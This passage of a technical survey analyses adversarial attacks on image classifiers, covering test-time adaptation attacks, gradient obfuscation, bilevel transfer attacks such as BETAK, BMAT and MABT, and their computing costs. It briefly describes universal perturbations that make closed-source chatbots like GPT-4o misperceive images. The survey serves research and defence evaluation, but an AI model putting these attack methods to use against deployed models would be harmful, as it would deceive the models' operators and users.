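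The two losses turned out to conflict in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. Simply adding them reduced the average success rate to 38% in a test on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 87% for the attack loss alone. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore give priority to the attack. Let $a$ be the gradient of the attack loss and $c$ the gradient of the stealth loss. The perturbations move against a direction $d$ that solves

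$$\max_d\; \min\big(a^\top d,\; c^\top d\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - a\|_M \le \gamma\|a\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant below 1, unrelated to the weights of the normalisation layer. The objective is the smaller of the two predicted improvements, and the constraint keeps $d$ close to $a$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_M$ gives more weight to movement from $a$ towards $c$, especially when $a$ and $c$ point in very different directions. Since $d$ is less than $\|a\|$ away from $a$, it can't point against $a$, so a small enough step lowers the attack loss. Projection into the budget can break this guarantee, but did so in only about 3% of steps. With this rule, the average success rate was 91%.

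The next table compares the method with FCA, an earlier attack that Nguyen and Nguyen adapted to use a trigger. The ranges cover five adaptation methods.

| Dataset | New attack, wave pattern | New attack, patch | FCA, wave pattern | FCA, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 90–96% | 79–93% | 52–63% | 50–59% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67–81% | 88–93% | 44–54% | 71–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 95–97% | 88–92% | 87–96% | 72–86% |

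On CIFAR-10-C, the new attack also changed the overall distribution of predicted labels less than FCA did, with a KL divergence from the unattacked distribution of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for FCA. The evidence for stealth is weaker on measures of the predictions' entropy and their consistency when the images are cropped or flipped, because the full method did hardly better on these than the attack loss alone.

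### Replacing the mean with the median

An operator could stop attacks on the batch statistics by using the training statistics instead, but would then lose the benefit of adaptation. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues mixed the two sets of statistics, but used only the training ones in the last few layers. This roughly halved the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C, with almost no loss of accuracy.

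*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the mean $\mu$ with the median. An attacker can move a mean any distance with a single extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. In the earlier example, the 10 malicious images move the mean by 0.4 but would move the median by only about 0.07 if the benign values follow a bell curve.

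MedBN protects only the centre, because it still computes the spread as an average of squared distances from the median. The standard deviation in the example therefore still doubles. Park and colleagues also tested a median-based measure of spread, which gave a strong defence but substantially reduced ordinary accuracy.

They attacked both versions with the Distribution Invading Attack on heavily corrupted images. The figures are for models that adapt only their batch statistics.

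| Dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | Success with the mean | Success with the median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Park and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against MedBN. It penalises any gap between the median of the malicious images and that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN, it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 18% for the plain attack. An attacker would use the plain attack instead, so this test is weak evidence about the worst case.

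Nguyen and Nguyen had about 80% success against MedBN, which they attribute to computing the perturbations on the initial model, with ordinary means, instead of on the version with medians. A small change to a value moves the median only if that value is the middle one, so almost none of the malicious pixels receive a gradient through the median. Means do not block gradients in this way, and perturbations computed with them still work on the version with medians. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker also controls the trigger on the victim's image. But they suggest that part of MedBN's apparent strength comes from blocking the attacker's gradients rather than from resisting the attack.

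### Classifiers that read fitted weights

The same doubt arises for models that fit a small network to each input. An implicit neural representation is a network $F_\theta$ that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. To represent an image $x$, an optimiser adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the image:

$$R(x) = \arg\min_\theta \|F_\theta - x\|.$$

A weight-space classifier $M$ then receives the fitted weights instead of the pixels. This can save computation when the data are large, as with three-dimensional shapes. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, all images in a dataset share most of the weights, and each image has its own vector of 512 numbers, fitted in 10 gradient steps.

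The attacker perturbs the image and wants to maximise $L(M(R(x+\delta)), y)$ within a budget. The classifier never sees the image, so the gradient has to pass through $R$, which is an optimisation run. The researchers tried four ways to compute it, each with up to 100 rounds of attack:

- Full unrolling runs all 10 fitting steps and backpropagates through every one.
- Truncated modulation optimisation (TMO) starts from the weights fitted to the clean image, runs only 5 steps on the perturbed image and backpropagates through those.
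- BOTTOM runs all 10 steps, as the victim does, but divides them into segments of 5 and backpropagates only within each segment.
- Implicit differentiation fits the perturbed image with a separate optimiser and computes the gradient from the final weights alone.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.1% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 97.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits).

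| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 8/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 16/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 | MNIST, 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | 79.1% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 80.3% |
| TMO | 77.0% | 64.0% | 44.0% | 37.0% | 70.4% |
| BOTTOM | 79.0% | 65.8% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 69.8% |
| Implicit differentiation | 82.6% | 79.2% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 91.9% |

The implicit attack was clearly the weakest. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch: implicit differentiation assumes a completed fit, but the model runs only 10 steps. The mismatch is largest for features that the fit learns slowly. If the fit uses step size $\alpha$ and the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, then after $K$ steps the weights have moved a fraction $1-(1-\alpha h)^K$ of the way to their fully fitted values in that direction. With $K = 10$, this is 99.9% if $\alpha h = 0.5$, but only about 10%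 if $\alpha h = 0.01$. The implicit gradient is computed as if both directions were fully fitted, so the attacker may use the budget on fine detail that the victim barely learns in its short fit.

Full unrolling has no such bias, yet both truncated attacks did better, especially at large budgets. The researchers attribute this to vanishing gradients. Small gradients are probably not the whole explanation, because the attacks use the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps. The exact gradient may also point in a direction that is useful only for very small changes to the image.

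### Robust, or only hard to differentiate?

Four conventional image classifiers lost much more accuracy under PGD than the weight-space classifier did under any of these attacks. One possible explanation is that the fitting removes the perturbation. Short fits capture the broad structure of an image first, and the researchers found that the difference between clean and perturbed images had nearly vanished by the time the fitted weights entered the classifier. Another is that harmful perturbations exist but the attacker's gradients don't lead to them, a problem known as gradient obfuscation.

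To decide between the two, the researchers used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real fitting process in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces its derivative with that of a simpler function, here the identity. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 8–10% on MNIST and about 16% on Fashion-MNIST. They concluded that the apparent robustness was largely due to gradient obfuscation.

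The BPDA figures are puzzling, however, because they hardly depend on the budget. Accuracy on MNIST was 9.5% at 4/256 and 7.6% at 32/256, so nearly all the damage would have to come from changes smaller than 4/256. At that budget, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy only to 96.8%. The AutoAttack results at the largest budget are easier to interpret. There it reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 5.0%, compared with 34.1% for the best unrolled attack, so harmful perturbations existed within the budget and the unrolled attacks missed many of them.

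A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better one may succeed. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine defences that optimise the input or the model at prediction time, and found all nine weaker than reported. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 51.0% to 3.7% for one defence, and from 69.7% to 33.7% for another. Four made an already robust model slightly worse, and the defences took between 2 and 518 times as long as the model alone.

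No single attack exposed the weaknesses of all these defences. Where differentiating through the optimisation was impractical, Croce and colleagues used BPDA, though they warn that the identity approximates the optimisation less well as the number of steps grows. They also used attacks that need neither this gradient nor an approximation of it. One such attack, which uses only the predicted label, reduced a defence's accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the underlying model's accuracy without the defence. For defences that use random numbers, they averaged the gradients over several runs.

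Transfer attacks from the underlying model are another useful check, but they can overstate robustness if many of the transferred images are unchanged. The developers of one defence transferred images produced by AutoAttack, which returns the original image whenever it fails. The underlying model was already robust, so most of the transferred images were clean. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this method, but 52.2% when they pushed every image as far as possible towards an error before transferring it. The underlying model had 53.9%, so the defence had not helped.

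When a defence learns from the whole test batch, perturbing that batch also changes the model under attack, and the attack has to account for this. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tried attacking the current model, letting the defence adapt to the perturbed batch, then attacking the new model. This was weak because the defence, given a batch that fools one model, may learn another that resists it. They then searched for a single perturbed batch that fools a family of models, each adapted to a slightly different batch, which does not require the derivative of the adaptation. Under this attack, the defence DENT improved on ordinary adversarial training by less than 3 points, although its developers had reported gains of more than 20.

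Chen and colleagues found one kind of test-time learning that withstood all their attacks better than a fixed model. The defender repeats adversarial training on each new batch with fresh random numbers, which the attacker can't know in advance. The result covers only the attacks they tried, and a stronger one could reduce the gain.

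## Does optimising an attack's starting point or update rule help it fool unseen models?

In transfer attacks, perturbations that fool the surrogate model often fail on the victim model. Some methods therefore treat the attack on the surrogate as an inner problem whose result the attacker has to predict, and use an outer problem to improve that attack's starting point or update rule.

### Why PGD overfits its surrogate

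PGD climbs the surrogate's loss, which curves in ways that other models' losses don't. For example, suppose an attacker changes one pixel by $\delta$, which must stay between $-1$ and $1$. This changes the surrogate's loss by $\delta - \delta^2$ and the victim's by $\delta$. One full-sized step of the fast gradient sign method takes $\delta$ from 0 to 1. PGD with small steps stops near $\delta = 0.5$, where the surrogate's loss peaks. PGD therefore raises the surrogate's loss more, by 0.25 instead of 0, but raises the victim's less, by 0.5 instead of 1.

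*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports this pattern for malware detectors. The paper computed perturbations on a neural network and tested them on a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The single-step method scored 19.4% higher than PGD on average. The paper attributes this to PGD fitting the local curvature of the neural network, while the random forest's decision boundaries have a different shape.

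More steps don't help much either. Liu and colleagues' BMAT experiments used ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 surrogate. In them, PGD fooled ten victim models 13.4% of the time on average after 10 steps, 14.1% after 20 and 13.7% after 40.

Attackers can reduce overfitting without solving a nested optimisation problem. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes two common approaches. One smooths the search, such as by adding momentum, as the MI attack does. The other transforms the image during the attack, such as by randomly resizing it, as the DI attack does.

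### Nesting one attack in another

The surrogate's loss alone can't show whether a perturbation will transfer. The nested transfer attacks therefore add a helper model, a second model that the attacker can inspect and that stands in for the unknown victims. If $s$ is the starting point of the inner attack, the attacker solves

$$\max_{s \in S}\; L_{\text{help}}\big(x + \delta_K(s)\big), \qquad \delta_0 = s, \quad \delta_{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_k + \alpha \nabla_\delta L_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta_k)\big).$$

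The inner attack uses only the surrogate, and the outer problem evaluates its result on the helper model. An attacker who has a helper could also attack both models at once, so experiments should compare a nested method with that simpler attack as well as with PGD on a single surrogate.

### Learning the update rule

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, kept the starting point as it was and learned the update rule. In their method, MAMA, a small recurrent network replaces the sign function in PGD. It processes each pixel separately, takes the current gradient and a memory of earlier ones, and returns a direction $g_t$. With $w$ for the network's weights, the outer problem is

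$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( L(x_t) - \lambda\,\|g_t - \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x_t)\|^2 \Big)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the perturbed image at step $t$ and the average covers many images and models. The second term keeps the learned rule close to PGD's, which made training faster and more stable.

The projection's derivative is zero for any pixel that a step pushes outside the budget, so the gradient with respect to $w$ can vanish over a long attack. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the projection in the attack but treat its derivative as the identity when they backpropagate.

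A rule learned on one set of models may also suit only those models. To prevent this, MAMA sets aside one of its four training models in each round. It takes a trial step that improves the rule on the other three, measures how well the changed rule attacks the fourth, and adjusts $w$ to do well on both the three and the fourth. This adjustment requires differentiating through the trial step, so MAMA contains a second nested problem.

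Yang and colleagues tested the learned update rule on models outside its training set, and it transferred to them. But the attack still used those models' gradients to make the adversarial images, so the experiment does not test transfer attacks as defined here.

The gains were also very small. Yang and colleagues combined the rule with ODI, an attack that chooses varied starting points, and tested it on 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy under attack was 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points lower than with ODI alone, or 5 to 18 more errors on a test set of 10,000 images. On one of two ImageNet models, the rule did no better than AutoAttack. Strong white-box attacks may already find nearly all the errors in these models, leaving little for a better rule to add.

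### BETAK: unrolling the inner attack

*Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tunes the starting point by unrolling. Its method, BETAK, runs 10 gradient steps on the surrogate, measures the helpers' loss, and backpropagates through the steps to the starting point. It then moves each pixel of the starting point by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the helpers' loss, and repeats the process 10 times. The inner steps use the gradient itself instead of its sign, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

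BETAK finds the step at which the perturbation fools the helpers least, as measured by the outer loss, and backpropagates only through the steps up to that point. Ordinary truncation instead keeps the last steps of a run. BETAK therefore improves the attack at its weakest step, which comes early if the attack gets stronger as it proceeds. When the weakest step is the first, the hypergradient is just the helpers' ordinary gradient with one second-derivative correction.

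In the experiments, this rule shortened the backward sweep considerably. It made little difference to the attack's success with 10 inner steps, but with 20, leaving it out weakened the attack on some victim models.

The next table gives success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The researchers measured BETAK's gains against BPA, an existing attack that changes how gradients pass back through the surrogate. An asterisk marks a victim that also served as a helper.

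| Victim | PGD | BPA | BETAK, one helper | BETAK, two helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 16.3% | 35.4% | 50.1%* | 53.3%* |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 13.4% | 30.1% | 37.0% | 45.1%* |
| Four other convolutional networks | 25.9% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 8.4% | 18.1% | 20.9% | 24.4% |

With two helpers, BETAK beat BPA by 15 to 18 points on the helpers themselves, but by only 6 to 7 on the other victims. An average over all nine victims would therefore overstate how well the attack transfers. The three adversarially trained networks also share the helpers' Inception-type architectures, so they are not entirely new to the attacker. This does not seem to have inflated BETAK's gain on them, which was slightly smaller than its gain on the four unrelated networks.

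The paper's headline 53.41% increase in success is a relative gain on one adversarially trained network, where the success rate rose from 18.2% to 27.9% with a stronger base attack than PGD.

### BMAT: a surrogate that resists

Yaohua Liu and Jiaxin Gao, who worked on BETAK, published two more methods with Yifan Guo in 2026, so the comparisons between the three methods come from overlapping teams.

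In BMAT, from August 2026, the surrogate's weights also change during the inner attack. Liu and colleagues write the inner problem as

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\; \max_{\omega}\; -L_{\text{sur}}(\omega, x + \delta) - \tau L_{\text{sur}}(\omega, x).$$

The perturbation $\delta$ raises the surrogate's loss, while the weights $\omega$ change to lower it. The second term keeps the surrogate accurate on the clean image. In effect, the surrogate undergoes a few steps of adversarial training on the image under attack, and the perturbation has to keep fooling it as it adapts. The method includes this step because perturbations that fool robust models tend to transfer better. One backward pass supplies the gradients for both updates, and the weights are reset to their original values for each new batch.

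BMAT uses implicit differentiation with conjugate gradient, instead of unrolling, for the outer problem. The final attack runs from the learned starting point, normally on the unchanged surrogate. The helper model in the main experiments was Inception-v3, which was not among the ten victim models. With PGD as the base attack, average success across all ten rose from 13.4% to 18.4%. Success rose from 20.1% to 28.0% on the four convolutional networks, from 8.4% to 11.6% on the three adversarially trained models, and from 9.4% to 12.5% on the three transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

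BMAT also attacks segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene. These models are usually scored by the mean overlap between the predicted and true regions, which was 72 to 80% without an attack. With a transformer called Segformer as the surrogate, PGD reduced Segformer's own score to 1.9% but left eight convolutional victims at 27 to 35%. BMAT reduced Segformer's score to 2.7% and the victims' scores to 9 to 14%. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of helper, which was a convolutional network like the victims.

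Another test supports that suspicion. In an attack with a convolutional surrogate, Liu and colleagues replaced a convolutional helper with Segformer. Segformer's score under attack fell from about 30% to 12%, while the score of Setr, the other transformer, fell only from about 45% to 42%.

### MABT: resizing and a gap penalty

For MABT (September 2026), Liu and colleagues made the helper models from the surrogate itself. They fine-tuned the surrogate for 10 epochs and added random noise to its weights to make three slightly different copies. The attacker needs no second architecture, and the optimisation uses none of the victim models.

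MABT also applies a simple operation to the perturbed image before passing it to the surrogate. By default, it shrinks the image to 0.9 of its size and enlarges it again, which blurs fine detail. The argument is that resizing removes some of PGD's drift away from the surface near which natural images are thought to lie. This is a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and different models are more likely to agree near it. Liu and colleagues present resizing as a practical approximation that does not project the image onto the surface.

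The comparison of MABT with BETAK used 12 victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, GAA is a 2025 attack that combines several gradients.

| Base attack | Added method | Six convolutional networks | Three adversarially trained networks | Three transformers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 22.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
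| PGD | BETAK | 30.9% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| PGD | MABT | 43.4% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| MI | None | 33.7% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 23.4% |
| MI | BETAK | 43.9% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 30.9% |
| MI | MABT | 65.4% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 46.4% |
| GAA | None | 37.1% | 18.2% | 14.0% | 26.6% |
| GAA | BETAK | 45.6% | 23.5% | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| GAA | MABT | 65.8% | 37.4% | 28.5% | 49.3% |

BETAK's helper in this comparison was Inception-v3, which is also one of the six convolutional victims. This favours BETAK, but MABT still did better with every base attack. BETAK's 30.9% is much lower than the 56.7% average for the same six networks in the 2024 results. The PGD figures hardly differ between the two papers, so the 2024 version of BETAK probably also used BPA's changes to the surrogate.

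An attack's success depends as much on the type of victim as on the method. With PGD as the base attack, MABT nearly doubled success on convolutional networks like its surrogate, but it still failed about seven times out of eight on transformers. Defences that randomise the input also limited the gain. Success rose only from 12.1% to 13.9% against random resizing and padding, but from 16.9% to 36.2% against a defence that removes noise.

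### Does the end of the attack depend on its start?

If the inner problem has a single optimum and the attack reaches it, the starting point doesn't affect the result. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* that methods that learn a good starting point for training have the same problem, because the starting point's influence vanishes as the number of inner steps grows.

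In a real network the loss has many peaks, and the starting point can decide which one the attack reaches. Suppose the surrogate's loss is $-(\delta^2 - 1)^2$, with equal peaks at $-1$ and $1$, and the helper's loss is $\delta$. An attack that starts at $-0.3$ ends at $-1$, which lowers the helper's loss, while one that starts at $0.3$ ends at $1$, which raises it. After many steps, the derivative with respect to the starting point is almost zero, because a small shift rarely changes which peak the attack reaches. BETAK can still make progress because its outer update uses only the sign of the hypergradient, so even a tiny positive value moves the starting point towards the better peak.

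BMAT's gradient is harder to interpret. The starting point does not appear in BMAT's inner objective, which makes the mixed derivative in the implicit formula zero, and therefore the gradient too. Liu and colleagues reply that by the inner solution they mean the response after a finite number of steps, "rather than an exact global minimizer". The result of a short attack does depend on its starting point, so this reply justifies the nested problem, but not the formula, which does not account for the attack's steps.

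BMAT's equation 6 also omits the minus sign that normally appears in front of the inverse Hessian in the implicit hypergradient. For an ordinary inner problem, the printed version would make the attacker step in the wrong direction.

Two substitutions would turn the printed formula into a sensible update. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the inner objective and $\nabla F$ the outer gradient at the end of the inner attack.

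- If the starting point counts as the perturbation itself, the mixed derivative equals $H$. The formula then reduces to $H H^{-1} \nabla F = \nabla F$, the ordinary outer gradient.
- If the identity matrix replaces the mixed derivative, the damped formula becomes $(H + \rho I)^{-1} \nabla F$. Apart from its scale, this is the exact hypergradient of a different inner problem, which adds a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\delta - s\|^2$ on the distance from the starting point.

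Neither version needs a minus sign, so one of them may be closer to what BMAT computes. Rajeswaran and colleagues deliberately use a penalty like the second one. The penalty keeps the solution dependent on the starting point however long the inner run lasts, and it makes implicit differentiation valid. An attacker could add the same penalty to BMAT's inner objective.

MABT explicitly makes the first substitution, using the gradient at the inner solution in place of the gradient with respect to the starting point. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the same shortcut in first-order MAML, a simplified method for learning starting weights. In the one-pixel example, two gradient steps of size 0.25 shrink a shift in the starting point to a quarter of its size, while the shortcut treats the shift as unchanged. This error is harmless when the outer update uses only the gradient's sign.

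With more pixels, the shortcut can also get the sign wrong. Suppose the inner attack takes one gradient step of size 0.25, and $H$ couples two pixels, with 2 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. Raising the first pixel of the starting point by 1 then raises that pixel in the result by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.375. If the helper's gradient at the end is $(1, 0.2)$, the exact hypergradient is $(0.425, -0.275)$, so the attacker should lower the second pixel, but the shortcut raises it.

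The published settings make the shortcut an even rougher approximation. MABT's inner attack takes a single sign step of size 1.0. If this is on the same scale as the budget of 0.03, the step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient far outside the budget, and the projection returns it to the edge of the budget, wherever it started. A small change to the starting point then almost never changes the result, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere. This reading fits the finding that MABT's success hardly depended on the inner step size.

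The gap penalty probably has little effect on the update's direction. By default, the algorithm multiplies the helpers' gradient by 100, subtracts the gap term, and takes the sign. The gap term can therefore reverse a pixel's direction only if it is more than 100 times as large as the helpers' gradient there. Liu and colleagues argue that the gap term can still matter where that gradient is weak.

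MABT's convergence proof assumes that the shortcut's average squared error shrinks as the number of outer steps grows, so it does not establish that the shortcut is accurate. The proof also leaves out the sign function that the experiments use.

MABT takes one large step on the surrogate, computes the helpers' gradient at that point, and moves the starting point in that direction. It does this three times before the main attack begins.

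### How much does the nested search add?

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of MABT separately, with PGD as the base attack.

| Version | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks | Transformers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| Nested search only | 30.8% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 20.0% |
| Resizing only | 29.2% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Both | 43.4% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 28.6% |

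Resizing the image helped as much as the nested search, and helped more on the victim models least like the surrogate. The nested search alone raised success on transformers by only 0.4 points. Together, the two added 13.4 points, more than the 9.8 points they added separately, so the nested search is not redundant.

The nested search alone also did about as well on convolutional networks as BETAK, which unrolls the inner attack, with rates of 30.8% and 30.9%. BETAK did about 2 points better on the other victims. This suggests that an accurate hypergradient adds little here, though it is not a clean test of the gradients because the two methods used different helpers.

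MABT creates its helpers the same way as MBA, an existing attack that fine-tunes the surrogate and samples several versions of its weights. PGD on the MBA models, without the nested search, succeeded 19.0% of the time, only one point less than the nested search. Combining MBA with the nested search worked better than either alone, raising success to 26.8%. DI, an attack that uses random resizing, reached 31.7% without any nested search, compared with 28.6% for PGD with all of MABT. Adding MABT to DI raised success to 43.8%.

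The operation applied to the image also makes a large difference. Reducing the number of brightness levels worked as well as resizing, with an average of 28.6%. Removing noise with a neural network gave only 21.3%, while passing the image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, gave 33%.

The most informative test of BMAT removes the second architecture. Liu and colleagues instead sampled the weights of the ResNet-50 surrogate to make a Bayesian version of it, which they used as the helper. The table compares this single-surrogate version with the main one.

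| Attack | Four convolutional networks | Three adversarially trained networks | Three transformers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| PGD with BMAT, Inception-v3 helper | 28.0% | 11.6% | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD with BMAT, single surrogate | 30.8% | 10.4% | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| PGD with MBA | 26.8% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 16.4% |
| PGD with MBA and BMAT, single surrogate | 41.1% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 25.3% |

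BMAT therefore improves on PGD even without a second architecture. But nearly half of the single-surrogate gain comes from one victim, MobileNet, where success rose from 36.6% to 63.2%, and MBA produced a similar jump there without any nested search. On the other nine victims, BMAT raised average success from 10.8% to 14.0%, and on ViT, one of the transformers, success rose only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

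The advantage also shrinks when the competing attack is stronger. An attack that combined random resizing, momentum and MBA reached 43.9%. Adding single-surrogate BMAT raised this to 46.8%, or to 48.7% when the surrogate kept adapting during the final attack. On transformers, the version without this continued adaptation gained only 0.3 points.

Segmentation tests examined the effects of BMAT's two parts. With the convolutional model DeepLabv3 as the surrogate, tuning the starting point lowered the score of a deeper version of that model from 9.6% to 4.0%, but slightly weakened the attack on Setr, whose score rose from 43.4% to 44.4%. Also letting the surrogate's weights adapt lowered Setr's score to 42.6%, but slightly weakened the attack on the convolutional victims. Tuning the starting point therefore helped mainly against models similar to the surrogate.

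Targeted attacks, which try to make a model give a particular wrong label, still do not transfer reliably to unseen models. MABT raised PGD's average targeted success rate from 0.01% to 0.24%, and its best combination with other attacks reached 2.8%.

A learned starting point may be more useful when the attacker can reuse it. BETAK, BMAT and MABT compute a new one for each image or batch. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead learned one from many targets. Their attacker wants a single perturbation that makes a chatbot see a chosen target, such as a cat, in any image. The attacker has only a few images for each new target, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. Fifty steps from the learned starting point did as well as or better than 300 from scratch. The complete attack beat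 the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, both since superseded, though these gains also reflect changes to the attack's loss.

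## How do cost and speed compare with other attacks?

A learned starting point can save steps in later attacks, but finding it takes extra computing time, as does any nested search. Running times from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different hardware, models and batch sizes. Counting passes through the model gives a rough common measure.

### Counting passes

Let one unit of cost be a backward pass together with the forward pass before it. A PGD attack of $T$ steps then takes $T$ units. A nested attack takes about

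$$T \times M \times (K + rs + 1)$$

units. Here $T$ is the number of outer steps, $M$ the number of models the attacker simulates, $K$ the number of inner steps, and $s$ the number of inner steps the attacker differentiates through. The 1 stands for the gradient of the outer loss. The factor $r$ is the cost of going back through one inner step, which means differentiating a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues put this at two to three times the operations of the backward pass alone. If a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, which is a common rule of thumb, $r$ lies between 1.3 and 2.

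An outer step with one simulated model and one inner step takes 3.3 to 4 units, compared with 1 for a PGD step. With ten inner steps, it takes 24 to 31 units, or 14 to 15 if the attacker differentiates through only the last two.

Memory use depends on $s$ rather than $T$. PGD stores the intermediate results of one pass at a time, however many steps it runs, while plain unrolling stores those of $s$ inner steps at once unless the attacker uses checkpoints and recomputes the rest. Implicit differentiation stores no history, and its compute depends on the number of Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about $r$ units.

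The next table shows typical settings. The last column matters most because an inner step can involve a single image or a whole training set.

| Attack | Outer steps | Inner steps | Simulated models | What one inner step processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | 60 | 2 | 24 | Batches that together cover the whole training set |
| Witches' Brew | 250, from each of 8 starts | None | 1 | – |
| White-box unlearning attack | Up to 5,000 | 1 | 1 | The forget set |
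| Distribution Invading Attack | 500 | None in the main version | 1 | – |
| BETAK | 10 | 10 | 1, plus helpers | The image under attack |
| BMAT | 3 | 10 | 1, plus a helper | The image under attack |
| MABT | 3 | 1 | 1, plus 3 helpers | The image under attack |

### Transfer attacks at an equal budget

In their BMAT paper, Liu and colleagues compared several transfer attacks, giving each the same number of backward passes. The attacks included BETAK, which unrolls the inner attack; BMAT, which uses implicit differentiation; and RAP, a single-level attack that searches for perturbations in flat regions of the loss. The paper doesn't name the GPU, so the ratios between running times are more useful than the times in seconds.

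| Attack | Backward passes | Average success | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 8.2% | 2.68 s | 3.2 GB |
| PGD | 40 | 8.0% | 3.15 s | 3.2 GB |
| RAP | 40 | 5.4% | 3.07 s | 3.8 GB |
| RAP | 400 | 9.7% | 6.91 s | 5.5 GB |
| BETAK | 40 | 12.1% | 6.37 s | 22.7 GB |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.0% | 4.64 s | 7.9 GB |

BMAT had the highest success rate. It took about 1.5 times as long as PGD with the same number of passes and used 2.5 times the memory. BETAK took twice as long as PGD and used 7 times the memory, as expected for an attack that stores its inner steps.

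These ratios understate the extra work. Raising PGD from 10 passes to 40 added only 0.47 seconds, or about 0.016 seconds per pass, so roughly 2.5 of the 3.15 seconds for 40 passes must be fixed overhead, such as loading images. If the overhead is the same for every attack, PGD itself took about 0.6 seconds, BMAT 2.1 and BETAK 3.8. By this estimate, BMAT did more than three times as much work as PGD, and BETAK six times as much.

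The budget of 40 is also not quite equal across methods. In a related test, Liu and colleagues compared 40 steps of PGD with BMAT, which ran three outer steps of ten inner steps each and then a final attack of ten steps. The inner and final steps alone add up to 40, which leaves out the helper's gradients and the Hessian-vector products. BETAK's published settings of ten outer and ten inner steps would take more than 100 passes, so it might do better with its usual budget than with 40, though it would also take longer.

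PGD would not have caught up if given the extra time. In the related test, its average success was about 14% after both 20 and 40 steps, while BMAT reached 17.2% and 18.6% with the same nominal numbers of steps. Liu and colleagues don't explain why PGD's success is so much higher here than in the table above. RAP improved with more passes, but even with 400 it took longer than BMAT and succeeded less often. For a fixed surrogate, changing the attack is therefore a better use of time than running PGD for longer.

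A third test measured how BMAT's running time depends on its settings. PGD took 6.82 seconds, while BMAT took 8.78 seconds with one outer and one inner step, 9.73 with three of each, and 10.57 with five of each. BMAT's relative gain in success over PGD was 21% with one of each and 35% with three of each, so the additional steps were worth the small increase in time.

The times rise much more slowly than the cost model predicts. Running five outer steps with five inner steps each involves 25 times as many inner steps as running one of each, but it added less than two seconds. With five inner steps per outer step, going from one outer step to five added only 0.57 seconds. Set-up probably accounts for much of the measured time, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a much larger search would take.

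### Transfer attacks against a stronger baseline

PGD is a weak baseline for transfer. Liu and colleagues also compared BMAT with DI-MI, which combines random resizing with momentum and has no nested search. They processed one image at a time, which makes the running times easier to interpret.

| Attack | Average success | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-MI | 39.5% | 0.347 s | 399 MB |
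| DI-MI with MBA | 43.9% | 0.348 s | 992 MB |
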